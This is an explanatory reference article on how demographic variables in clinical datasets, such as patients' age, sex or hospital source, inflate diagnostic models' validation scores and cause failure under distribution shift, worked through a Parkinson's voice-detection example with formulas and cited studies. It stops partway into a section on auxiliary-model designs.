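# Demographic Shortcuts in Clinical Datasets: Inflated Validation Scores and Failure Under Distribution Shift

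## What is a demographic shortcut in a clinical dataset?

A diagnostic model learns from the records of people whose disease status is already known. In many such datasets, the people with the disease differ from those without it in age, sex, race or education, and a model can use this difference to tell them apart. Such a difference often exists among future patients too, but a demographic shortcut is one that exists only or mainly because of how researchers or hospitals gathered the records. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well during development and fail in a clinic.

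Suppose a research team wants to detect Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder that mostly affects older people, from voice recordings made on a phone. The team recruits 1,000 patients from neurology clinics and 1,000 healthy volunteers through an online advertisement. Of these, 900 patients but only 200 volunteers are aged 60 or over. Everyone holds an "aaah" for ten seconds and fills in a form with their age and sex.

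The diagnosis is the *label*, which is what the model has to predict. The inputs are *features*: measures of pitch and steadiness from the recording, plus the answers on the form. Age and sex are *demographic features*, a term that covers any such attribute a model either receives directly or can recover from its other inputs. Deleting the form would not entirely remove them, because a voice gives some indication of the speaker's age. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call the ease of recovering such attributes "subgroup separability".

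The *main model* takes the recording as input. Some teams add a smaller *auxiliary model* that uses the demographic features, and combine the two outputs. A *demographic baseline* is a model trained only on demographic features, and it shows how high a score is possible from age and sex alone. That score depends heavily on the *age gap*, which is the difference in mean age between people with and without the disease, measured in standard deviations. If the patients average 73 years and the volunteers 52, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group, the age gap is 2.1.

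The team would normally estimate how well the model works using *cross-validation*. They would split the 2,000 people at random into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part had been used once for testing. The result is an *offline score*, which measures performance on people who are new to the model but come from the same sources as the training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that a random split draws the training and test examples from one population. Cross-validation can therefore detect that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that recruitment was flawed. A second dataset from elsewhere is a better check, but it will also lack severely ill patients if they are hard to recruit everywhere.

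The usual offline metric is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignores the voice and flags everyone aged 60 or over gives 0.85. In a random pair of one patient and one volunteer, the patient is in the older band and the volunteer in the younger one 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Both are in the same band 26% of the time, and these ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

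AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model puts 100 people at 30% risk, about 30 of them have the disease. A model can rank people well and still give risks that are far too high.

Both measures are useful only as estimates of how the model will perform in the *target population*, the patients on whom doctors will use it. If the team plans to use its detector in a tremor clinic where nearly every patient is over 60, the age rule will flag nearly every patient. *Distribution shift*, also called "dataset shift", is any difference between the training data and the target population in features, labels or the relation between them.

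### Shortcuts and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the word "shortcut" its current meaning in machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. Its toy example is a network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to sort by position, so it classifies new pictures with the same layout correctly, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. Nothing in the training pictures shows that the network was meant to sort by shape.

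In clinical work, it is more convenient to apply the word *shortcut* to the cue than to the rule that uses it. A shortcut is then a cue that predicts the label in the dataset through a relation that may not hold where doctors will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a computer-science paper with no clinical content, gives a stricter formal definition. It splits the input into a core part C and a spurious part S. Given C, S and the label Y are dependent in training but independent in deployment. For the Parkinson's detector, C is whatever the disease does to the voice and S is age. Among people whose voices show equal signs of disease, age still helps to identify the patients in the dataset but would not help in the clinic. Age seldom meets the second condition exactly, because it usually keeps some predictive value in the clinic, though much less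 than in the dataset. The practical question is how much of that value it loses.

A *confounder* is a variable that causes two others and so produces an association between them. In an example from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), sunlight damages skin cells and raises vitamin D, so vitamin D levels predict skin damage without causing it. In the running example, age is a confounder because it raises the risk of Parkinson's and also changes the voice. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) treats age as a confounder in this sense in Parkinson's data from phone sensors.

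Confounders are defined by what causes what, while shortcuts are defined by what changes between the dataset and the target population. In a clinic whose patients matched the dataset in every respect, age would still be a confounder but not a shortcut. A variable can also be a shortcut without being a confounder. If the online advertisement had reached mostly university graduates, education would predict good health in the dataset without affecting Parkinson's or the voice.

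Many papers use "shortcut" and "confounder" interchangeably. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for one phenomenon. Dockès and colleagues object to this usage. They argue that confounding is a problem when estimating a treatment's effect, whereas a predictor needs only an association that holds. For example, a raised temperature is a useful sign of an illness whether it causes the illness or results from it.

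### Where the correlation comes from

Demographics can correlate with diagnosis because the disease really is more common in some groups, as Parkinson's is among older people and men. *Cardiovascular risk factors and Parkinson's disease in 500,000 Chinese adults* reports a rate of hospitalised cases of 1.6 per 100,000 person-years among people aged 50 or under when they joined the study, and 48.8 among those over 70. Willis, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Parkinson disease in North America*, call age the primary risk factor. They also report that among Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public insurance programme, the yearly rate of new cases was 277 per 100,000 for men and 161 for women.

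Recruitment can create a correlation between demographics and diagnosis, or enlarge a real one. Willis and colleagues put the prevalence of Parkinson's at 572 per 100,000 people aged 45 and over, so a random sample of 2,000 people of that age would contain about 11 patients. That is too few to train on, so researchers commonly find their cases in one place and their controls in another. mPower, an American study run entirely through a phone app, is a real counterpart of the running example. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) reports that any adult in the United States with a suitable iPhone and comfortable English could join as a control, and that participants reported their own diagnoses. Of those who answered the question, 1,087 reported having Parkinson's and 5,581 did not. Very few of the younger participants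 had a diagnosis, so *PhoneMD* (2018), a project to detect Parkinson's from these data, kept only people aged 45 or over. The link between age and diagnosis in mPower partly reflects the disease and partly reflects who downloads a health app, and those users may not resemble a clinic's patients.

A correlation can also come from unequal access to diagnosis, or from unequal labelling of people who do reach a doctor. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give the example of a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. The dataset includes only people who get to a dermatology clinic, so if access differs by race, the proportion of malignant lesions in the dataset can differ by race for that reason alone. Even among hospital patients, a definite diagnosis often exists only for those whom clinicians chose to test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026),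 in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study this in patients with suspected acute coronary disease, most of whom never have the invasive examination of the arteries needed to confirm it. Labels can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Jones and Glocker imagine a hospital that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, and does so less accurately for reports in some languages than in others.

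A table of ages and diagnoses does not show which of these processes produced it. Jones and colleagues stress that a legitimate link and a spurious one can produce identical patterns in the data, so telling them apart requires knowing how the clinic or study worked.

### Why the same variable can be a risk factor or a shortcut

As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist in a setting without the dataset's biases. The answer depends on both the variable and how it is used.

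Using age can make the Parkinson's detector more accurate in one setting and less accurate in another. When a health service screens adults of all ages, age is a sound risk factor because a 75-year-old is far more likely to have the disease than a 35-year-old. A model that ignored age would give worse estimates for both. But when a neurologist uses the detector on people who already have a tremor, most of them are around 70, and those with Parkinson's are about as old as those with other conditions. The model has learned from the contrast between clinic patients and internet volunteers that being over 60 is strong evidence of disease, so it will give high scores to most of the neurologist's patients.

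Even in the screening programme, where age is a real risk factor, recruitment can change how strongly age is linked to the outcome in the data, so a model may give age too much or too little weight.

Jones and colleagues use Alzheimer's disease as their example of a legitimate link between a demographic attribute and a diagnosis. They argue that age is a recognised risk factor, that the association will persist in clinical practice, and that a model that reads brain scans should take account of it. This reasoning applies only if the ages of people with and without the disease in the dataset roughly reflect those of future patients. If the healthy controls were university students, much of the link between age and diagnosis would be an artefact.

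Demographic features can also help a model when a disease is equally common in every group, because the disease may look different between groups. Breast cancer presents differently in men and women, partly because of breast density, so a model that accounts for sex can read the image better. Jones and colleagues call this a presentation disparity. Such a disparity can also be spurious. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the disease will look more advanced there, and a model may pick up marks of the region's scanners.

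### Kinds of distribution shift

In *covariate shift*, the mix of features X changes while P(Y | X), the probability of the disease label Y given those features, stays the same. For example, a clinic might see older people than the study did, while a person of a given age with a given voice is equally likely to have Parkinson's in both places. Age differences between hospitals are common. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, patients at Emory University were younger on the whole than those at Duke, where the model came from.

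Models can often still perform well under covariate shift. Dockès and colleagues point out that a flexible model with enough data can learn the correct relation at every age, whereas an overly simple model may fit only the ages that dominate the training set. Neither has any data on ages missing from that set. Castro and colleagues describe a further complication, using a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained mostly on younger men with high-resolution scans and then used on an older population with ordinary scanners. Age and image quality change together, and the model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer risk.

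In *label shift* (also called "prior probability shift" or "prevalence shift"), the frequency of the disease, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features among people with the disease and among people without it, P(X | Y), stays the same. In the invented dataset, half the people have Parkinson's, as do 900 of the 1,100 people aged 60 or over (82%). At a clinic where 10% of people have Parkinson's, but 90% of those with it and 20% of those without it are still 60 or over, the share with Parkinson's in the older group falls to 33%. The age rule's AUROC is still 0.85, because AUROC depends only on how the features are distributed among people with the disease and among people without it. However, a model that still predicts an 82% probability of Parkinson's for the older group is badly calibrated.

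Bayes' rule corrects this without retraining. The team multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the odds of disease in the clinic to the odds in the dataset. Here that gives odds of 4.5 × 1/9 = 0.5, or a probability of one third. Corrections of this size are not unusual. About 16% of the mPower participants who answered the question about Parkinson's reported having it, compared with 0.57% of North Americans aged 45 and over.

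The hardest case is a *change in the relation between feature and label*, where P(Y | X) differs. In the invented dataset, 11% of people under 60 and 82% of people 60 or older have Parkinson's, so the odds are 36 times higher in the older group. If the figures in the tremor clinic are 45% and 50%, the odds are only 1.2 times higher. Correcting for prevalence does not fix this, because it multiplies both groups' odds by the same number and leaves the ratio at 36.

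Labelling practice can also change the relation, and Parkinson's in very old people may be an example. Willis and colleagues found that the rate of new diagnoses fell after age 85 in cohorts where specialists confirmed each case, from 222 to 165 per 100,000 in one Californian health plan. The rate kept rising in the insurance and administrative records of Medicare and Ontario. Willis and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that specialists' criteria miss mild disease in people who have several other conditions, though the confidence intervals are wide at those ages and the populations differ in other ways. A model would learn that risk falls after 85 if it were trained on the specialists' labels, but that it rises if trained on the administrative ones.

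## How does a demographic variable raise a validation score?

A demographic variable raises a validation score when patients and controls in the dataset differ on it, for whatever reason, and the model can use the difference. An age gap of 15 years adds the same amount to the AUROC whether the disease is more common in older people or the researchers happened to recruit young controls.

### A model with one signal and one demographic variable

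A simple model, built for this reference with invented numbers, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a voice recording yields a single number, the signal, which averages 1 standard deviation higher in patients than in controls. The patients are also 1.5 standard deviations older on average, or 15 years if the standard deviation is 10 years. Both signal and age follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in each group, and the two are unrelated within each group.

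For a variable of this kind, Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the AUROC from d, the difference between the two means in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares a random patient with a random control. The difference between their values has mean d and standard deviation √2, since the variances of the two values add. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.760 for the signal alone and 0.856 for age alone.

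The best way to combine the signal and age is a weighted sum. Logistic regression gives each variable a coefficient equal to its difference in means divided by its variance, which is 1 for the signal and 1.5 for age. On the combined score, patients average 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 points more than controls, and the standard deviation within each group is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.803. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives d = 1.803, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.899.

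Age has therefore lifted the score from 0.760 to 0.899. It also hides how good the signal is:

| Difference in signal (standard deviations) | AUROC, signal alone | AUROC, signal and age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.899 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.933 |

A team whose recordings contained no information about the disease would still report a validation score of 0.856. If the team then found a signal that scored 0.760 by itself, adding it would raise the combined score by only 0.043.

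Even a rough estimate of age can raise the score. Suppose the team deletes the form, but the model can still estimate age from the recording, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10 years. The age gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.06 standard deviations of the estimate, but the combined AUROC is still 0.849.

With real data the formula is only approximate, though often close. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 people hospitalized in Ontario with heart attacks, using age alone to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUROC was 0.759, and the version of the formula that allows for unequal spreads gave 0.760. In simulations, the formula's errors grew as the variable's distribution became more skewed.

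Age gaps can be larger than the one in this model. In *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting diseases with an electronic nose, age alone distinguished healthy controls from the disease groups with an AUROC of 0.967, because most of the controls were younger. By the formula, that AUROC corresponds to an age gap of about 2.6. Age alone also gave AUROCs of 0.803 for tuberculosis and 0.678 for lung cancer, which *Breath-Dx* attributes to the higher incidence of both diseases in older people.

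### Why cross-validation cannot detect the problem

All five folds in cross-validation come from the same recruitment, so patients are about 15 years older than controls in each of them. The age coefficient the model learns from four folds therefore also fits the fifth, and the test score is again about 0.899. Recruiting more participants in the same way would only make this estimate more precise.

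Patient-level splitting, which keeps all of one person's records in the same fold, solves a different problem from demographic shortcuts. It prevents a model from scoring well by recognising people whose records were in the training data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured its effect on a public Parkinson's dataset with 195 voice recordings from 32 people. The AUROC was 0.892 when they split the recordings at random, partly because the model was recognising people, and 0.693 when they split by person and changed nothing else.

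Age can help a model recognize individual people. In another dataset, 42 people with Parkinson's each made about 140 recordings, which a model used to predict how severe their symptoms were. Age differs between people but hardly changes from one recording to the next, so a model can use it to identify someone from the training set and predict the severity recorded for them there. Splitting the data by person, so that no one appeared in both the training and test sets, cut R², the share of variance explained, from 0.105 to slightly below zero. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the model's apparent skill came largely from identifying individual patients.

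Patient-level splitting stops a model from using age to recognise individual patients, but it doesn't remove the age gap between patients and controls. A blood dataset in the same audit shows that recruitment differences can also remain after such a split. It has one sample from each of 59 people, so no one could appear on both sides. Enrolment codes in the file names show two recruitment groups, one with 18 patients and 18 controls, the other with 22 patients and one control. Group alone predicted diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.749. Gene activity in the blood distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.906 even among patients alone, so a model could learn the group from the blood. There also seems to be a real disease signal, since the AUROC for diagnosis was 0.838 within the balanced group, although the confidence interval ran from 0.626 to 1.

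A label-permutation test does not reveal the shortcut either. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among all participants, retrains the model, repeats this many times, and checks whether the real score beats the shuffled ones. The null hypothesis, as *ADHD classification by a texture analysis of anatomical brain MRI data* states it, is that the labels are independent of the features. Shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and every feature, including age, so the shuffled scores fall to about 0.5. A model given a useless signal and an informative age variable scores 0.856 and passes easily. The test correctly finds that some feature predicts the diagnosis in this sample, but that feature may be age.

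Shuffling only among people of similar age would preserve the link between age and diagnosis. In the worked model, the shuffled scores would then centre near 0.856, and the score from voice would have to exceed that number instead of 0.5. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) uses such restricted shuffles to measure how much of a confounder a model has learned.

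### How recruitment changes the age coefficient

Who gets into a study can change what a model learns about age. For people of a given age, the ratio of cases to controls in the sample equals the ratio in the population multiplied by the ratio of their chances of selection. In logarithms, this is:

log-odds of disease in the sample = log-odds in the population + log [P(selected | case, age) / P(selected | control, age)]

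*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) derives a general version for health records. The form above assumes that selection does not depend on the signal once diagnosis and age are known. Two patients of the same age must be equally likely to join, whatever their voices sound like, and so must two controls of the same age. The extra term then contains age but not the signal.

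The Parkinson's dataset from the previous section can illustrate the formula. Suppose the team recruited from a million people, 0.5% of whom have the disease. In this population, 90% of people with Parkinson's and 50% of people without it are 60 or over. The table compares two ways of recruiting 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls. In both, clinics enrol one in five patients, regardless of age.

| | Cases under 60 | Cases 60 or over | Controls under 60 | Controls 60 or over | Odds ratio for age |
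|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 500 | 4,500 | 497,500 | 497,500 | 9 |
| Controls of all ages equally likely to join | 100 | 900 | 500 | 500 | 9 |
| Younger controls more likely to join | 100 | 900 | 800 | 200 | 36 |

In the first study, selection depends on diagnosis alone. In either age band, a person with Parkinson's is 199 times as likely to take part as a person without it. This multiplies the odds of disease by 199 in both bands, so the odds ratio between the bands remains 9. In a logistic regression, only the intercept changes, by log 199, or 5.3. *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, derives this from Bayes' rule and credits the general proof to *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979). The result lets epidemiologists estimate odds ratios from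 studies in which half the participants are ill. The first study's predicted risks are far too high for the population, but the correction for prevalence described earlier would fix them.

In the second study, the online advertisement makes controls under 60 four times as likely to join as older ones. This multiplies the odds ratio by four, to 36, the figure in the original invented dataset. The age coefficient rises from log 9 (2.2) to log 36 (3.6). Age is therefore partly a real risk factor here and partly a shortcut. The model estimates only the product of the two effects, and Kundu and colleagues stress that this kind of bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

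Selecting younger people more often does not change the odds ratio if it happens by the same factor among patients and controls. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that the odds ratio in the sample equals the true odds ratio multiplied by the interaction between the two variables in their effect on selection. If the team had recruited its patients through the same advertisement, and under-60s had been four times as likely to respond in both groups, the interaction would be 1 and the odds ratio would still be 9.

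The formula also shows how much of the gain in the first calculation could come from recruitment. Suppose patients in the population are only 0.5 standard deviations older than people without the disease, but the team recruited controls who were one standard deviation too young. With controls of representative ages, the signal and age together would have given an AUROC of 0.785. Age would then have added 0.025 to the signal's 0.760, and the choice of controls accounts for the other 0.114 of the gain.

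If the assumption about the signal holds and the model includes age, recruitment distorts only the age coefficient. Leaving age out can shift the distortion to other variables. Aigner, Grittner and Becher (2018), in *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies*, give an example in which smoking is the risk factor and education affects who volunteers. People with less education are more likely to smoke, and 20% of them join as controls, compared with 80% of other people. If the model omits education, the estimated odds ratio for smoking is 2.70 instead of the correct 2.25. Including education corrects the smoking estimate, but education's own coefficient is wrong. Similarly, if the model omits age, a voice feature that changes with age can pick up part of the recruitment effect.

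The assumption can also fail outright, because selection can depend on the signal itself. For example, people whose Parkinson's has made their speech hard to understand may be more likely to see a neurologist. In the heart patients studied by Schubert and colleagues, doctors chose whom to examine invasively partly from the ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and partly from symptoms that an ECG model does not receive. Someone with a normal-looking ECG usually has the examination only if something else is worrying, so a normal ECG is less reassuring than usual among examined patients. Three models trained on examined patients reached AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 in that group. Among patients who had no such testing, the same models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing, and adjusting the age coefficient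 would not have fixed them.

### When age, sex or missing values identify the source

Researchers often combine datasets to get enough patients. If the disease is more common in one dataset than in another, anything that reveals where a record came from helps predict the diagnosis. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding such errors, describes the general case, in which a model uses the batch as a surrogate for the outcome.

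Demographic variables can indicate the source of a record even if they are unrelated to the disease. In this invented example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 people. Within each hospital, age, sex and record completeness are the same for people with and without the disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | AUROC within each hospital | AUROC when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 40% | 10% | – | – |
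| Aged 60 or over | 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Male | 70% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Education recorded | 100% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Name of hospital | A | B | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Hospital A supplies 400 of the 500 people with the disease (80%) and 600 of the 1,500 without it (40%). Suppose a rule ranks everyone from A above everyone from B. Given a random pair of one person with the disease and one without, it ranks them correctly 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6) and ties them 44% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Age, sex and the presence of an education entry each imperfectly indicate the hospital. A model that uses all three can approach 0.70 but not exceed it, because they contain no other information about the disease.

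Software often turns missing entries into a feature without anyone intending it. If a team fills every blank with zero or "unknown", that value gives the model a marker for hospital B. The marker would remain if the team deleted the education values but kept a column showing whether they exist.

The effect persists when the model also has a real signal. The signal from the first calculation gives an AUROC of 0.760 inside each hospital. A model that also adjusts its scores for the hospital's disease rate reaches 0.826 on the pooled data, although it is no better at separating the sick from the healthy in either hospital. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this the "AUC paradox". Its simulations also produced a pooled AUROC that was too low when the model gave lower scores to the dataset with more cancer.

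Real hospitals can differ more than these two. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The mean age was 63.2 at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at the NIH, a difference of about one standard deviation. If ages are roughly normal, a random Mount Sinai patient is older than a random NIH patient about 76% of the time, so age alone predicts the hospital fairly well. The patient's sex was available for only 1,122 of the 3,807 images from a third source, in Indiana, but for nearly all of Mount Sinai's.

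The X-ray model did not require these clues, since a network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether a pneumonia model would use this information, Zech and colleagues drew samples with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied the rate at each of the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the offline score was higher than when the rates were equal, but the score on the Indiana images did not improve.

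A team can calculate this risk before training a model. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) gives a formula that works for any number of datasets and needs only the size and disease rate of each. The formula gives the AUROC that results from scoring each person by their dataset's disease rate, as in the two-hospital example. For five collections of speech recordings, with depression rates from 11% to 52%, this AUROC was 0.697.

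Polak and colleagues then trained models on six kinds of speech features. Cross-validation on the pooled data gave AUROCs of 0.629 to 0.725, even though no speaker appeared in both training and test folds. When they held out one whole collection at a time, AUROCs were 0.434 to 0.475. Some of that drop could come from differences in language or recording conditions, so they also removed participants until depression was equally common in every collection. For one widely used speech model, this reduced the gap between pooled and held-out AUROCs from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without changing the depression rates left the gap at 0.209. The confidence interval after equalising ran from −0.067 to 0.115, so a modest gap may remain, but most of the original gap depended on the unequal depression rates.

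## Why do models built on demographics fail when the population changes?

A model's weights don't change after training. If a model learned its weight for age from patients who were 15 years older than the controls, it will apply the same weight in a clinic where the two groups are the same age. In the simple model of voice and age from the previous section, this reduces performance.

### AUROC when the age gap changes

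In that model, the combined score is the voice signal plus 1.5 times age, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose a hospital uses it in a population where people with the disease are g standard deviations older than people without it, and the signal works as well as before. People with the disease then score 1 + 1.5g points higher on average. The standard deviation within each group is still 1.803, so:

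AUROC = Φ((1 + 1.5g) / (√2 × 1.803))

The table compares this with the signal alone and with a model whose weights the hospital has refitted to the new age gap.

| Age gap in the target population | Original weights | Signal alone | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (as in training) | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.760 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| 0 | 0.653 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
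| −0.5 | 0.539 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| −1 | 0.422 | 0.760 | 0.841 |

With no age gap between people with and without the disease, the model does worse than the signal alone, because age adds variation unrelated to the disease. For example, the age term gives a healthy 75-year-old 2.25 points more than a 60-year-old with Parkinson's, while the disease raises the signal by only 1 point on average. When the gap is negative, people with the disease are younger on average, so the age term tends to add more to the scores of people without it.

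The age term helps as long as the combined score separates the groups better than the signal alone. The signal separates them by 1 standard deviation, so the two are equal when (1 + 1.5g) / 1.803 = 1. This gives an age gap of g = 0.803 / 1.5 = 0.535, or a little over five years. If the gap is smaller, the hospital would get a better ranking by ignoring age.

For a signal of strength s and a training gap of a, the same steps give a break-even gap of s(√(s² + a²) − s) / a, which is always less than half the training gap. The break-even gap is 0.36 for a signal of 0.5 and 0.62 for a signal of 1.5, so a model with a weak signal benefits from the age term even when little of the training gap remains.

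Real age gaps can be about this large. In *High Frequency Remote Monitoring of Parkinson's Disease via Smartphone* (2016), the 121 participants with Parkinson's averaged 57.6 years and the 105 controls 45.5, a gap of just under one pooled standard deviation. Given a signal of strength 1, the age term in a model with these weights would improve its predictions only if patients in the clinic were more than about five years older, on average, than the other people there.

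These break-even values assume that ages are as spread out in the target population as in the training data. A narrower spread does less harm. If everyone in the clinic were exactly 70, the age term would add the same amount to every score and would not change the ranking. A narrower spread can also shrink the age gap without making the coefficient wrong. Suppose ages within each group have a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 10, and people with the disease are 3.75 years older, a quarter of the original gap. With ages in decades, the correct coefficient is the difference in means divided by the variance, or 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5, the same as in training. The age term then raises the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.812.

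Experiments on real patient data show the same pattern. Chaibub Neto and colleagues trained Parkinson's classifiers, with and without adjustment for age, on features that a neural network had learned from the motion sensors of phones in the mPower study. They tested the classifiers on one set with the same link between age and diagnosis as the training data, and on another with the link reversed. Across 100 random splits, the classifier with no adjustment for age had the highest AUROC on the first set and the largest drop on the second.

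In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays selected so that effusion and sex were strongly correlated. They then tested it on 21 mixtures ranging from that correlation to its reverse. The AUROC fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the training data. Sex was an easy cue for the model to use, because a simple classifier identified it from the same image features with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion.

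### Damage to calibration

In a logistic regression, an age coefficient of 1.5 multiplies the odds of disease by e^1.5, or about 4.5, for each standard deviation increase in age. The model applies this factor even in a population where age does not predict the disease.

Suppose half the participants in the training data had the disease, and the patients averaged 70 years old and the controls 55. A hospital then uses the model in a clinic where 10% of people have the disease and the average age is 70 both for people with it and for people without it. The table shows the model's predictions for people whose voice signal is halfway between the patient and control averages, and so favours neither diagnosis.

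| Age | Predicted risk | After correction for the disease rate | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 41% | 7% | 10% |
| 70 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 80 | 93% | 61% | 10% |

The third column uses the correction for a changed disease rate described earlier. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives it for any number of possible diagnoses. Here the correction divides everyone's odds by 9, which lowers all the predictions, but the model still gives an 80-year-old 90 times the odds of a 50-year-old with the same voice.

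Saerens and colleagues assume label shift, which means that the proportion of people with the disease changes but the distribution of features among people with the disease, and among those without it, stays the same. That assumption fails here because people without the disease are 55 years old on average in the training data and 70 in the clinic.

Hospitals often don't know the disease rate among their own patients. Saerens and colleagues offer a way to estimate it, which starts from the training rate, corrects every prediction, takes the average corrected prediction as the new rate, and repeats until the rate settles. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, this procedure estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. But its estimate can be badly wrong when the age gap changes. In the clinic above, it would settle on a rate of about 80% because it would count the patients'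 ages as evidence of disease, and the corrected risks would be even higher than the original ones.

A team could also refit the intercept and the overall slope of the score on local patients. With no age gap, the best slope is 1 / 3.25, or 0.31, which makes the predictions much less extreme. About 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% would then have the disease. However, rescaling shrinks the useful voice coefficient and the useless age coefficient by the same factor, so the AUROC stays at 0.653. The predicted odds still rise by a factor of 1.6 per standard deviation of age.

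Correcting the age coefficient requires disease rates for each age. In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, Tasche (2023) proves a version of the correction in which the multiplier depends on the feature that has shifted. In the original invented dataset, the odds of Parkinson's were 0.125 among people under 60 and 4.5 among older people. In the tremor clinic they were 0.82 and 1. The correction therefore multiplies the predicted odds by 6.5 for younger patients and by 0.22 for older ones. The ordinary correction, which uses only the overall disease rate, would barely change the predictions because about half the people in both places have the disease.

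This version also relies on an assumption that *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) named "sparse joint shift". The label and a few features may change together, but the other features must keep the same distribution given the label and those few features. For the Parkinson's detector, 70-year-olds without the disease would have to sound the same in the clinic as in the study. That is doubtful in a tremor clinic, because its patients without Parkinson's have other disorders, while the study's controls were healthy volunteers.

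Sun and colleagues extend the estimation procedure similarly. Their model predicts disease and sex jointly, and they use unlabelled X-rays from the target population to estimate how common each combination is there. In their experiments, the adjusted model did better than both the unadjusted model and models trained to ignore sex, but the method needs calibrated predictions and training data that record sex.

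### Why voice and age together are harder to transfer

Diagnostic models often use both causes and effects of a disease as features, and a change of population affects the two differently. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) analyzes the simple cases. If every feature is an effect of the disease, such as a voice change, a change in the mix of patients is a label shift, which harms calibration but not the AUROC. If every feature is a cause, and only the mix of features differs, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUROC can change.

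A model that uses both causes and effects of the outcome has neither guarantee. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes this point about models that combine demographics with symptoms, since disease does not cause age and symptoms do not cause disease. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want dependable performance use only causes or only effects where possible.

Some evidence supports the distinction. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models and found that the variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times larger for prognostic models, which mostly predict from causes, than for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 validations tested diagnostic models, and many of those models probably included age as a predictor.

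### How teams build auxiliary models, and how each design fails

The calculations so far combine age and the signal in one weighted sum. In practice, teams, including those in the competitions covered later, add demographics in several ways.

| Design | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted blend | Demographics to one model, the clinical signal to another | A weighted average of the two predictions |
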